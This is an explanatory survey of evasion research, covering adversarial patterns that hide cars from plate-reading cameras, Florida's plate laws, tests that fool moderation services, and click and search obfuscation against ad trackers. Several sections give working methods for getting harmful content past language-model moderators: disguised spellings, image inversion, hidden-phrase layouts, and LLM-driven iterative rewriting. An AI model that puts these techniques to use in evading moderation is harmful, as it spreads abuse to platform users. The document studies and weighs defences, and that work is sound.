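Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports on an August 2026 demonstration in which the security researcher Bill Swearingen tried to hide a whole vehicle. He covered a small car in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a working camera made by Flock, which makes many of these readers. The camera filmed the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen says his patterns also defeat 11 open-source detectors. This is the only one of these tests to use a commercial roadside camera, but it involved a single car at a public event, and the success rate on ordinary roads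 could be very different.

Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train against them. This protects a pattern only until someone drives it past a camera, which records it. Anyone watching the footage can also see that the car has a very unusual paint job.

### Florida's plate laws

Operators can retrain their software, but legislators can also punish the driver. Florida did this in 2025 with the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), in force since 1 October of that year. Knowingly obscuring a plate had been a traffic infraction, and the act made it a crime. It also created separate offences for "license plate obscuring devices":

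| Conduct | Offence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly altering or obscuring a plate | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

A second-degree misdemeanour carries up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. The act covers anything that makes a plate's details hard to read or interferes with *recording* them. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) points out that this could include a decal like Jordan's, even though a police officer could read the plate easily. Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, objected that the act makes it a crime to challenge surveillance even when the driver has done nothing else wrong.

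The act also caused trouble for drivers with ordinary plate frames. It banned covering a plate's "primary features" without clearly defining them, and frames from car dealers often hide the name of the state or county. By March 2026 police had ticketed about 1,000 people and wrongly arrested one, according to NBC6 television figures cited in the Miami Herald's *Is your license plate frame illegal?* (2026). Some of those ticketed may have been hiding their plates on purpose, but there were enough complaints that the legislature returned to the subject within a year.

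In a December 2025 memo, the state's motor vehicle department had already said that only the plate number and registration sticker counted as primary features. *An act relating to transportation* (2026) then made this law. Governor Ron DeSantis signed it in April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to ClickOrlando's *New Florida license plate law takes effect this year* (2026). Drivers may now use a frame or decorative border that leaves the number and sticker visible.

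The 2026 act keeps the ban on devices meant to interfere with recording. It doesn't address borders that leave the number visible to people but are designed to confuse a camera, so a court may have to decide which provision applies. The law is unsettled elsewhere too. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue from statutes and earlier cases that their attachment is legal in Texas, and warn that where the law doesn't forbid such attacks, operators may have to make their software resist them. Swearingen's pattern covers the bodywork but not the plate, and Cluley considers it an open question whether that could become an offence.

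## Tests of live content-moderation services

Content-moderation services are easier to test than street cameras. Several companies offer their classifiers through an API, which lets other software submit a post or picture and get back a score or verdict. Websites without their own classifiers can use these services, and researchers can send them thousands of altered inputs and count how many verdicts change.

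### Insults that Perspective missed

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a comment's "toxicity", or how likely it is to be rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Soon after its launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from its demonstration page and misspelled the insults or broke them up with punctuation or spaces (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They knew nothing about the model and saw only the score after each attempt. Perspective handled some random misspellings, but a change that disguised an insult in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an evader could reuse it.

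The researchers also added "not" to the original phrases, which turned the insults into denials, but these still got high scores. A website that removed everything scoring above 50% would have let through all nine disguised insults and blocked all nine denials.

A year later, in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues resubmitted the same disguised insults to Perspective. Most now got high scores, so Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. They then tried a new disguise by running the words together and adding one friendly word. The table shows the average scores for the nine phrases.

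| Version of the phrases | February 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original insults | 85% | 94% |
| Insults disguised by Hosseini and colleagues | 14% | 72% |
| Insults disguised by Gröndahl and colleagues | not tested | 34% |
| Denials made by adding "not" | 76% | not tested |

With the new disguise, all nine phrases scored below 40%, the limit under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

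Nine phrases are a very small sample, but Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate-speech detectors from published research on much larger datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The new disguise reduced the scores of five detectors that process text as words from between 0.36 and 0.79 to almost zero, because they treat a run-together message as one unknown word. The scores of the other two, which process short strings of characters, fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

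Adding a friendly word to the end of a hateful message helps it evade moderation for the same reason that added words got spam past early filters, even though the message is still hateful.

Adversarial training brought most of the detectors close to their normal performance when the attack added harmless words or replaced letters with numbers. It barely helped the word-based detectors when the attack removed the spaces. Character-based detectors could ignore spaces, which lowered their scores by at most 0.03.

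### Jigsaw's character-level model

Jigsaw later built a model that doesn't depend on recognising whole words. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) that most language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which makes them vulnerable to misspellings. Their model reads the bytes that computers use to store characters, and learns during training which short runs of bytes to group together.

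To test the new model, the researchers replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes. They measured how often each model scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. All the models did about equally well on unaltered comments and worse as more letters were replaced, but the new model outperformed the others, including the existing Perspective, at every level of replacement. After training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the new model fully regained its original performance, scoring 86.0%. A rival model with the same training reached 84.5%, about two points below its original performance.

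Most of the other gains were outside ordinary English. On real comments that mixed languages, a larger version of the model scored 90%, while the existing Perspective, which didn't support all of those languages, scored 72%. On ordinary English comments, the larger model scored 97.7% and Perspective scored 97.4%. Even after extra training, the larger model scored only 61% on veiled hostility, such as slights without insulting words.

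Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages. The languages that Perspective already served, including English, kept their old models at first, though Jigsaw planned to move them over later. The launch therefore did not change how Perspective scored the kind of disguised English insults that Hosseini and colleagues had tested.

Outside researchers judged Perspective less favorably. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote new test sentences and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concentrates on negated insults, reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 test. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results for misspellings, but it could well be true of negation, which the 2018 test did not cover.

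Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It is not offering to help users move to another service.

### Simple changes to pictures

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial services that moderate images: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's moderation service. It tested seven changes that anyone can make with ordinary image software: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise, greyscale, colour inversion and swapped colour channels. None of these requires a copy of the model, a substitute model or any feedback from the service.

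They compared the three services on the same 1,000 pornographic pictures and calculated the attack success rate for each change. Pictures that a service had already missed when unaltered did not count as successful attacks. This separates robustness from accuracy, but it leaves out misses that a platform would also care about. OpenAI's service missed 88 of the unaltered pictures, more than the additional 74 that colour inversion got past it.

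Unlike inversion, greyscale and swapped channels, blur and noise vary in strength. They can be made so strong that nothing of the picture is left, and a "safe" verdict would then mean very little. Alecci and colleagues therefore used a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical pictures score 1. For each picture, they applied the strongest blur or noise that kept the score above a set minimum, and counted the verdicts that changed. The last row of the table shows the results for noise made of random black and white specks, with a minimum score of 0.6.

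| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures flagged, of 1,000 | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Success rate of colour inversion | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Success rate of swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Success rate of specks, with the similarity limit | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

Amazon's result for inversion is the outlier. The other fixed changes rarely worked on any of the services, so an evader who picked one of them at random would usually fail. The thresholds that the researchers had to choose for Amazon and Google may also explain part of the difference between companies. They counted any warning label from Amazon as "unsafe", but required a rating of "likely" or "very likely" from Google.

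The similarity limit is calculated rather than judged by people. A picture covered in specks can keep much of its structure and still be unpleasant to look at, which matters to a spammer who wants people to click on it. The limit did not apply to the fixed changes. Alecci and colleagues describe the inverted and greyscale pictures as recognisable, which is surely right for most of them, but an inverted picture has obviously been altered.

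OpenAI's service is free, so it received most of the remaining queries. It did much worse on other material. Inversion changed 21% of its "unsafe" verdicts on memes and 35% on a set of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, while greyscale changed 14% and 16%, respectively. In the second set, self-harm pictures were the easiest to get past the service and violent ones were usually the hardest.

A likely reason for this spread is that the pornographic pictures were clearer cases. OpenAI's service flagged 91% of them before any alteration, compared with 23% of the second set and 12% of the memes. If many of the flagged memes scored just above the threshold, a slight change could push them below it. The results don't include the scores, so this is a guess.

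Alecci and colleagues suggest that operators clean up pictures before checking them, check them more than once, add other classifiers and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. The researchers did not test any of these defences. Repeated checks would give harmless pictures more chances to be wrongly flagged.

### Rewriting a post until it passes

The altered pictures were fixed in advance, but real users can revise a post after the platform blocks it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, used language models to simulate such revisions. The team started from 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts included advertising, gambling, abuse, pornography and spam, and many used homophones or coded expressions, much like algospeak.

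The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. A language model rewrote all the posts in a group using the same strategy, and the moderator being tested judged the results. Another model scored whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The system then used the verdicts and the moderator's reasons to propose a new strategy, and kept it only if it scored higher. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and kept its meaning.

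The moderators were general language models with instructions for judging posts. These are results for five of the seven leading models, with the average for all seven:

| Moderator | Missed as first posted | Missed after 12 rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
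| Average of seven | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The figures in the first column are high partly because every post in the collection had already got past a platform's moderation, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary violations these models would miss. The increase is more informative because the moderators had the same instructions in both tests. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%.

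The rewrites also worked on models that weren't used to create them. Jian and colleagues tested 1,000 final rewrites made against one leading model on another, and between 49% and 55% still succeeded. This transfer rate is much higher than is usual for images, perhaps because the rewrites exploit expressions that many models can't interpret.

The results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate fell from 73% to 40% when a second model did the rewriting. A third model mostly refused or wrote harmless text, and succeeded only 12% of the time. The highest figure is the relevant one for an operator because an evader can choose whichever tool works best.

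Jian and colleagues' own check doesn't quite support their claim that their success rates are a conservative lower bound. They based the claim on the fact that people often recognised harm that the scoring model had missed. Of 272 rewrites that had passed moderation and that the model classified as still harmful, people agreed on 228. Of 166 that it classified as no longer harmful, people thought 128 still were. But the check sampled equal numbers of both kinds, whereas successes greatly outnumbered the rest in the main test. If the same error rates hold there, the true average is between 67% and 82%, which puts their 80.3% average near the top of the range, though even 67% is a serious failure rate.

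### Layouts that people can read and classifiers can't

Readers see a post as it appears on the screen, but a text classifier usually receives only a sequence of characters. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, exploited this by hiding short harmful phrases inside friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products, using spacing, emphasis and position to make the harmful words stand out to readers.

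The researchers began with 108 layouts and asked people which ones made the hidden phrase easiest to see. In a second round, participants said whether a text contained anything harmful and typed out what they had found. The two rounds had 370 participants in total. Ten layouts met the researchers' threshold of at least 80% of participants recognising the phrase, and the best reached 92%.

The researchers then submitted the texts to 13 moderation systems. The table shows how often some of these systems detected the original phrases and how often they detected the same kinds of phrases hidden in the best layout, with one attempt each. The ranges cover five kinds of harmful content.

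| System | Plain phrases detected | Hidden phrases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |

With three attempts, detection fell below 1%, using layouts that at least 86% of people could read.

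Participants knew they were looking for harmful content, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that someone scrolling through reviews would probably notice less. Separate groups shown harmless texts wrongly reported harm only about 3% of the time, so the high recognition rates are not due to people reporting harm regardless of what they read.

Even without visual emphasis, a harmful phrase mixed into friendly text got past Perspective about 70% of the time. The best layout raised this to 99%. Much of the attack is therefore the old trick of surrounding a bad message with good words, and the layout mainly helps people find the message again.

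An operator could strip out formatting before checking a post, but Yang and colleagues found that one layout would survive this and was still readable to about 80% of people. They also think telling a language model to look for hidden phrases is unreliable, because the result depends too much on the exact instructions. They suggest building the layout rules into the model or training older kinds of detector on examples, but give no results for either defence.

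A service could also give an image of the post, as readers see it, to a multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text. That might help with these layouts, but it would cost more, and other attacks target such models directly. Alecci and colleagues cite *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026), which is about content that people can read in a picture but multimodal moderators miss.

### Wrong flags on harmless text

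Neither Alecci and colleagues nor Jian and colleagues measured false positives, so a moderator that flagged every post would get a perfect score in their tests. This matters when using the results to design a defence. Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds for Azure and Perspective, and found that even the best settings did little against hidden phrases, while aggressive thresholds made the services much less accurate overall.

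Earlier tests show that certain words can put harmless posts at risk of being flagged as toxic. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to four friendly or neutral sentences, such as one praising some food, Perspective's scores rose from 2–6% to 68–85%. Lees and colleagues found that their model scored harmless sentences containing the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual" at least as high as toxic sentences without it about half the time or more.

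*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), an audit that Alecci and colleagues cite, describes commercial services that flag both too much and too little when posts involve hate speech against particular groups, or different ways of wording it. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors at once. Someone who writes about their own identity may lose a harmless post while a carefully worded attack on the same group stays up, and that person may then start disguising words too.

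### Whether newer models are harder to fool

Large language models do resist older attacks better. Yang and colleagues tested three that misspell or replace words. Between 8% and 10% of the altered phrases got past GPT-4o and 5–8% got past Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with about a third for Perspective and Azure. These figures include phrases that the services would have missed anyway, so they overstate the attacks' effect.

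That advantage did not carry over to the new layouts. Four older detectors, based on a type of language model from the late 2010s, caught only 60–69% of the plain phrases, far fewer than GPT-4o, but they caught 15–20% of the hidden ones, compared with at most 4% for GPT-4o. Better understanding of ordinary text did not bring better detection of disguised text, although the older detectors still missed at least 80% of the hidden phrases.

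The image tests support the same conclusion, though less firmly. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on GPT-4o, a large multimodal model. Google's service did slightly better than OpenAI's on all three fixed changes and about as well on specks. Google and Amazon don't publish enough about their models to show whether they are of an older type, so the test can't isolate the effect of the newer technology.

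Larger models seem to do a little better. In the rewriting test, three much smaller models missed an average of 91% of posts after 12 rounds, compared with 80% for the leading ones. The 91% average includes versions with extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. That training lowered one model's miss rate from 92.2% to 89.1% but made the other two slightly worse. A model trained on a fixed set of posts learns the disguises in that set, and the evader moves on to others.

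Newer models have already replaced several of the models tested, so the exact rates may be out of date. An operator would still be unwise to assume that upgrading solves the problem. Persistent rewriting defeated GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, almost three times out of four.

### What a test of one interface leaves out

These researchers tested classifiers, not whole platforms. An API classifies each input separately and returns the result immediately. A platform can also check an account's history, limit how often the account can post and send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and it may not tell the user that it has acted.

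Such measures would hinder some of these attacks much more than others. In the rewriting test, a group of 25 posts takes about 300 submissions over 12 rounds, and many are flagged, so someone using one account would probably lose it early on. The rewriting model also saw the moderator's reasons, which a platform's users may never see. The temporary block that Hosseini and colleagues suggested for users who fail repeatedly would be more useful against this attack than a better spell-checker.

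Account limits protect much less against an attack that needs only one attempt. Someone can invert a picture or use a ready-made layout without ever having a post flagged, and can work out the disguise on a public API before posting. Human reviewers can easily recognise these disguises, but they see a post only if something else sends it to them, such as a user report. The 5,002 Chinese posts came to light through user reports, after people had seen them.

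The API results are probably close to what an evader would experience on a small website that relies on a free moderation service and has no reviewers. On a large platform with several layers of defence, they measure how often one layer fails, but not how many violating posts stay up.

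## Field tests of false clicks and searches against tracking

Unlike moderation services, which classify one post at a time, advertising trackers compile a person's searches, page visits and clicks into a record that may cover months. They use it to infer what the person might buy, and sometimes their income or state of health. Disguising a single search would barely change this record, so some people add false searches, visits or clicks, a practice called obfuscation.

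### The case for false data

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote a book defending obfuscation, see it as a method for people who can't refuse surveillance. An essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019) also argues that opting out is futile. One of its examples is Go Rando, a browser extension that randomly picks a user's emotional reactions on Facebook.

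Nissenbaum also builds such tools with Daniel Howe. In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, they point out that someone who dislikes a search engine's tracking can switch to one that doesn't track. But advertising trackers follow people from site to site, and the only sure way to avoid them may be to stop using the web.

Obfuscation also doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. A proxy server can hide who is searching, but the user has to trust whoever runs it. Cryptography can hide a query from the search engine only if the engine takes part.

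Brunton and Nissenbaum ask anyone who builds such a tool whether its aim is worthy, and whether an alternative could achieve it with fewer drawbacks. The answer to the second question depends on whether the tool works, because a tool that doesn't work has the drawbacks without achieving the aim.

### TrackMeNot's dummy searches

Howe and Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends dummy searches, in August 2006, just after AOL disclosed the searches of 650,000 users. People had downloaded it more than 350,000 times by the time Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) described its design.

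The program starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. At intervals it sends one of them to a search engine, sometimes shortened or followed by related searches. It also takes new phrases from the result pages, including those for the user's own searches, so its dummy searches should gradually reflect the user's interests. It sometimes clicks on a result but avoids advertisements.

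Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could filter out TrackMeNot's dummy searches. They replayed a month of searches from each of 60 users in the AOL records while TrackMeNot ran alongside. They trained ordinary classifiers on each user's previous two months of searches and on a week of dummies from a separate copy of the program. On average, the classifiers recognised 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the dummies for real ones.

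The classifiers worked only when trained on the user's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained them on a different person's searches, the classifiers recognised none of the user's real ones. If someone had installed TrackMeNot before using a search engine, their real searches would have been much harder to identify, but few people did that.

The two averages probably make the attack look better than it was. The first uses the most successful classifier for each group of users. The simplest classifier, naive Bayes, recognised only about 21% of the real searches. The detailed results give error rates of 57% and 87% on the dummies for two groups of five users, which the 0.02% average must leave out. In both groups, a classifier recognised nearly every real search. If it did so by labelling most dummies as real too, that success means little. The average for the other 50 users is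 about 39%.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a tracker receives 10 real queries and 90 dummies, and its filter keeps 90% of the real queries and 5% of the dummies. That leaves 9 real queries and, on average, 4.5 dummies. Real queries then make up two thirds of what the tracker keeps, compared with a tenth of what it received.

The user can respond by sending more dummies:

| Dummies sent with 10 real queries | Real queries kept | Dummies kept | Share of kept queries that are genuine |
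|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 180 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 900 | 9 | 45 | 17% |

Peddinti and Saxena concluded that sending more dummy searches may not help. They simulated one user with TrackMeNot set to several rates, and one classifier recognised 56.25% of the real searches at every rate. But that figure doesn't show how many dummy searches the classifier also mistook for real ones.

At the highest rate, ten dummies a minute, the classifier mistook 0.06% of them for real searches. Over 30 days at that rate, the program would have sent 432,000 dummies, and the search engine would have kept about 260 as real. The percentages suggest that this user made only about 16 real searches, of which the classifier found 9. Dummies would then outnumber real searches in the filtered record by almost 30 to 1. At 30 dummies an hour, the classifier mistook none of them for real. So more dummies probably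 did help this user. When real searches are rare, even a low error rate can leave mostly dummies in the record, just as most of a moderator's flags can be wrong when violations are rare.

A tracker could still learn something about a person's interests from a search record that includes dummy queries. Nine searches about one illness stand out if the dummies are spread over hundreds of subjects.

### The designers' answer

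*TrackMeNot* (2011) acknowledges that the tool's first versions were "fairly simplistic" and gave no strong guarantee of privacy, and sets out to strengthen the protection.

Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, list attacks by other researchers that separated dummy queries from real ones by their meaning, their words or even their capital letters. As with altered photos, an operator that stored TrackMeNot queries can apply a new attack to all of them.

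Howe and Nissenbaum later accepted that the tool fails as protection if a search engine can pick out the real queries with high accuracy. They added that the tool might still succeed as a protest, or make filtering too expensive to be worthwhile. Houssiau and colleagues reject the protest argument because people install these programs for privacy and may feel safer than they are. That objection is strongest for someone with a particular search to hide, because a protest doesn't hide it.

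Bruce Schneier, a security expert, warned in 2006 that the program's dummy searches might cover sensitive subjects, so a user's record could include searches about bombings or HIV that they never made. The designers replied that users can choose which news feeds supply the phrases, but many people probably keep the defaults.

### A limit on any such tool

Houssiau and colleagues also proved that better dummies can solve only part of the problem. Their model sends *N* queries at once, one of them real, and assumes that nothing in the wording gives the real one away. Let *α*_cov be the chance that an attacker can guess the topic of the real query, and *α*_imp the chance that an attacker who already knows the topic can pick out the query itself. Then

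*α*_cov × *α*_imp ≥ 1/*N*.

If a user's real query is one of 100 queries spread evenly over ten topics, an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of guessing its topic. An attacker who learns the topic some other way, for example from a later purchase, then has a one-in-ten chance of picking out the real query. If all 100 queries are on different topics, the chance of guessing the topic falls to one in a hundred, but anyone who learns the topic can identify the real query.

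This model assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the user's habits. An advertising company may not try to filter out dummy searches if few of its users send them. But the model also favors the user by considering only a single query. Real searches come in sequences, and three successive searches about the same town are easy to spot among unrelated dummies.

### AdNauseam and its removal from the Chrome store

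Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv launched a second tool, AdNauseam, in 2014, according to Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling*. It blocks invisible trackers and hides ads, like an ordinary ad blocker, but it also simulates clicks on the hidden ads. If a user seems interested in everything, their clicks reveal little about what they really like.

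The designers wanted to protect users from profiling and malicious ads, give them a way to protest, and show users how advertisers saw them, through a browsable collection of the ads they had received. They also hoped that false clicks would make the combined data on everyone less valuable, whereas an ad blocker helps only the person who installs it. The effect would depend on how many people took part.

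Some of these goals conflict. A protest works best if the other side notices it, but an advertising network that notices the false clicks can discard them. Users can therefore choose what share of ads the program clicks. If ordinary people click one ad in 1,000, a user whose program clicks every ad produces as many clicks as 1,000 people who see the same number of ads, but is extremely easy to detect. At a setting of 1%, the user produces as many clicks as ten people and is harder to detect.

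AdNauseam's safety precautions may also prevent some ad networks from ever counting its clicks. It requests the page behind an ad but does not run the code that comes back, since that code could be malicious. Some networks register a click only once their code has run.

In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store and then blocked manual installation as well, which cut users off from their saved data. Users had downloaded more than 50,000 copies in about six months, most of them from that store. Google cited its rule that an extension must have a single purpose that is clear to users, and later added that one extension should not both block and hide things. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that resisting surveillance is a single purpose and that most ad blockers both block and hide. Google denied that the false clicks were the reason. Its explanation is hard to accept, because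 other extensions that both block and hide stayed in the store and an advertising company would have had an obvious reason to object to false clicks.

The AdNauseam project continued after the ban. According to *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025), the tool works on Firefox, Opera, Edge and Brave, and Chrome users can again install it by hand.

### Whether a billed click corrupts a profile

Lee McGuigan, a media researcher, tested AdNauseam with Nissenbaum for a January 2021 article in MIT Technology Review. They used test accounts for an advertiser and a website that showed Google's ads, and let AdNauseam click on the ads. Google accepted most of the clicks as genuine, charging the advertiser's account and crediting the website's, which earned about $100. The accepted clicks came from browsers that people were using and from three of the four automated browsers. InsideHook's *How to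 Confuse Google's Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes the conclusion that AdNauseam works "most of the time".

The test shows that Google's filter for fraudulent clicks missed most of the false clicks, even though the company had said it could detect them. But a billing system only has to decide whether to charge for a click. Working out a person's interests is a separate task, and the system that does it may give clicks little weight compared with searches and page visits, or may ignore people who click on far too much.

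Howe and Nissenbaum wrote in 2017 that a proper evaluation of AdNauseam needs evidence both that its clicks register and that they change the resulting profile. The 2021 test provided evidence only that the clicks register. To learn whether they change the profile, researchers would have to compare the interests that a tracker assigns to similar people with and without AdNauseam.

The false clicks may also have no real clicks to hide. With the default settings, users see ads only on sites that have promised not to track them, so trackers have no real clicks to record. In that case the false clicks can still add false interests to a profile, but they can't conceal true ones that a tracker learned from the person's browsing.

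### Dishonesty, waste and the advertisers' money

Critics call obfuscation dishonest because it feeds someone false information. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that the surveillance is secretive and evasive too, and that most people don't want it. This is a reasonable defence of misleading a tracker. It is less convincing when the one misled is an advertiser who has never tracked anyone and pays for a click from a person who will never see the ad.

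AdNauseam's developers argue that ads and trackers waste far more bandwidth than false clicks do. In their tests, pages loaded faster with AdNauseam than with no blocker or with the popular Adblock Plus. But uBlock Origin, the blocker on which AdNauseam relies, was faster than AdNauseam and contacted fewer outside companies, so it is the lighter option for someone who only wants to avoid tracking. The case for clicking depends on its value as protest and the harm it does to the combined data, and no one has measured either.

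Critics also say that people who avoid ads read websites at the expense of those who don't. Howe and Nissenbaum think this assumes that trackers are entitled to people's data. They object to tracking, not advertising, so AdNauseam leaves ads alone on sites that promise not to track and makes hiding ads optional. A site could also sell ads that match the page instead of the reader. *HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that such ads are about 52% less valuable, which would be a serious loss for a small publisher.

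The harshest accusation against AdNauseam is click fraud. Criminals who commit click fraud generate false clicks to collect money from advertisers, whereas AdNauseam's users gain nothing. Howe and Nissenbaum note that the intention to inflate earnings has been critical in court cases. The distinction matters for judging the user, but the advertiser loses the same amount either way. A false click can even benefit the website, as the $100 in the 2021 test shows, and Google usually keeps a share of what advertisers pay. AdNauseam can hurt the ad network only indirectly, if advertisers stop trusting the network's clicks and spend less.

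### Learning which pages to visit

HARPO, a research program by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't click on ads. It opens extra web pages in the background and learns which ones mislead trackers most. After each false visit, the program receives a reward of

*r* = *L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁ − *δ*(*n* − 1),

where *L*ₜ measures how distorted the tracker's view of the user is after visit *t*, and *n* is the number of times the program has chosen that page. The last term discourages repetition, which would make the false visits easier to notice, and *δ* sets how strongly.

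Training a program in this way takes a huge number of attempts, and the real tracker took about two days to update a profile. Zhang and colleagues therefore built substitute models from 10,000 artificial browsing histories, trained HARPO on those models, and relied on what it learned carrying over to the real systems. They then tested it on the interest profiles kept by Oracle, a large data broker, and on the bids ten companies made to show ads.

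The table shows the results for artificial users when false visits made up about a tenth of their browsing. The middle column gives the share of interests in the final profile that appeared only with obfuscation.

| Source of the false visits | False interests in the profile | Average bid per 1,000 ads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.29 |
| Random ad links, in the style of AdNauseam | 13% | $0.35 |
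| Mozilla's TrackThis list | 33% | $0.26 |
| Random product pages | 33% | $0.49 |
| HARPO | 43% | $1.82 |

This is direct evidence that false behaviour can change a commercial profile, but it also suggests that clicking ads at random is a poor way to do it. The comparison isn't quite fair to AdNauseam, though, because Zhang and colleagues visited links from a prepared list, while the program clicks ads on the pages a person is reading.

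Even when 43% of the interests in a profile are false, most are still true. On average, HARPO added 3.9 interests and removed 1.3. These figures imply that a typical profile grew from roughly six true interests to nine interests, about five of them true. The tracker has more interests to sort through, but it has lost only about a fifth of the true ones. Adding interests in cars and furniture doesn't hide someone's illness if the interest that reveals it stays in the profile.

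HARPO has a larger effect on bids, which rise to 6.3 times their normal level. Its false visits are to product pages, so advertisers probably conclude that the user is about to buy something. Zhang and colleagues count this as a gain in privacy because the advertisers have misjudged the person. But the user may also become a more attractive target, and advertisers pay more for an audience that isn't interested.

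When HARPO was trained to mislead interest profiles instead of bidders, bids only about doubled. With browsing histories from real AOL users, bids rose to 19 times the normal level, but mainly because they started at only $0.09. They reached $1.71, slightly less than for the artificial users.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on histories with and without false visits. For the same amount of distortion, HARPO was the hardest method to detect, and the AdNauseam and TrackThis versions were the easiest. All of them became easier to detect as the share of false visits rose. The detector used only the content of the pages, and a real tracker may have simpler clues. For example, a web page can check whether its tab is visible, and HARPO loads its false pages in hidden tabs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest changing the browser to conceal that the tabs are hidden.

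The test also assumes that the tracker has no earlier, unaltered history of the user, whereas Peddinti and Saxena gave their search engine two months of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users ask companies to delete old data under privacy laws. Otherwise, a tracker could compare the new interests with the old ones and distrust any that suddenly appeared.

HARPO addresses one of TrackMeNot's problems, the risk of gaining a false and embarrassing interest, by letting users name interests that the program should leave alone. In a test with five protected interests, the average number that changed per profile fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and HARPO distorted the other interests no less than before.

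### Crowds and shared accounts

Some people create noise without special software. In autumn 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota, where protesters were trying to stop an oil pipeline. Most of these users were somewhere else. A widely shared post had claimed that the local sheriff's department was using check-ins to identify protesters, which the department denied.

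Nobody has measured whether the check-ins protected anyone. They couldn't have confused the police unless the police were using check-ins, and even then the police could have ignored those from people whose other posts placed them far away. The check-ins were much more successful as a show of support, partly because everyone could see that they were false.

In 2020 a high-school student told a security conference that she and her friends shared Instagram accounts so that the company would see the mixed interests of a whole group. All the activity is real, so a filter for fake activity would find none. Instagram might still be able to separate the users by their phones or the times they are online, but no published measurement shows whether it does. Members of a shared account can also see each other's activity, so the teenagers gave up some privacy among themselves to gain some from the company.

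## Evasion found in posts, images and web pages

The researchers who tested TrackMeNot and HARPO knew which searches and visits were false because their own programs had produced them. People looking for evasion in ordinary traffic have no such record. They have to recognise it themselves, and successful evasion is the hardest to find.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether phishers use adversarial examples like those in laboratory research. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

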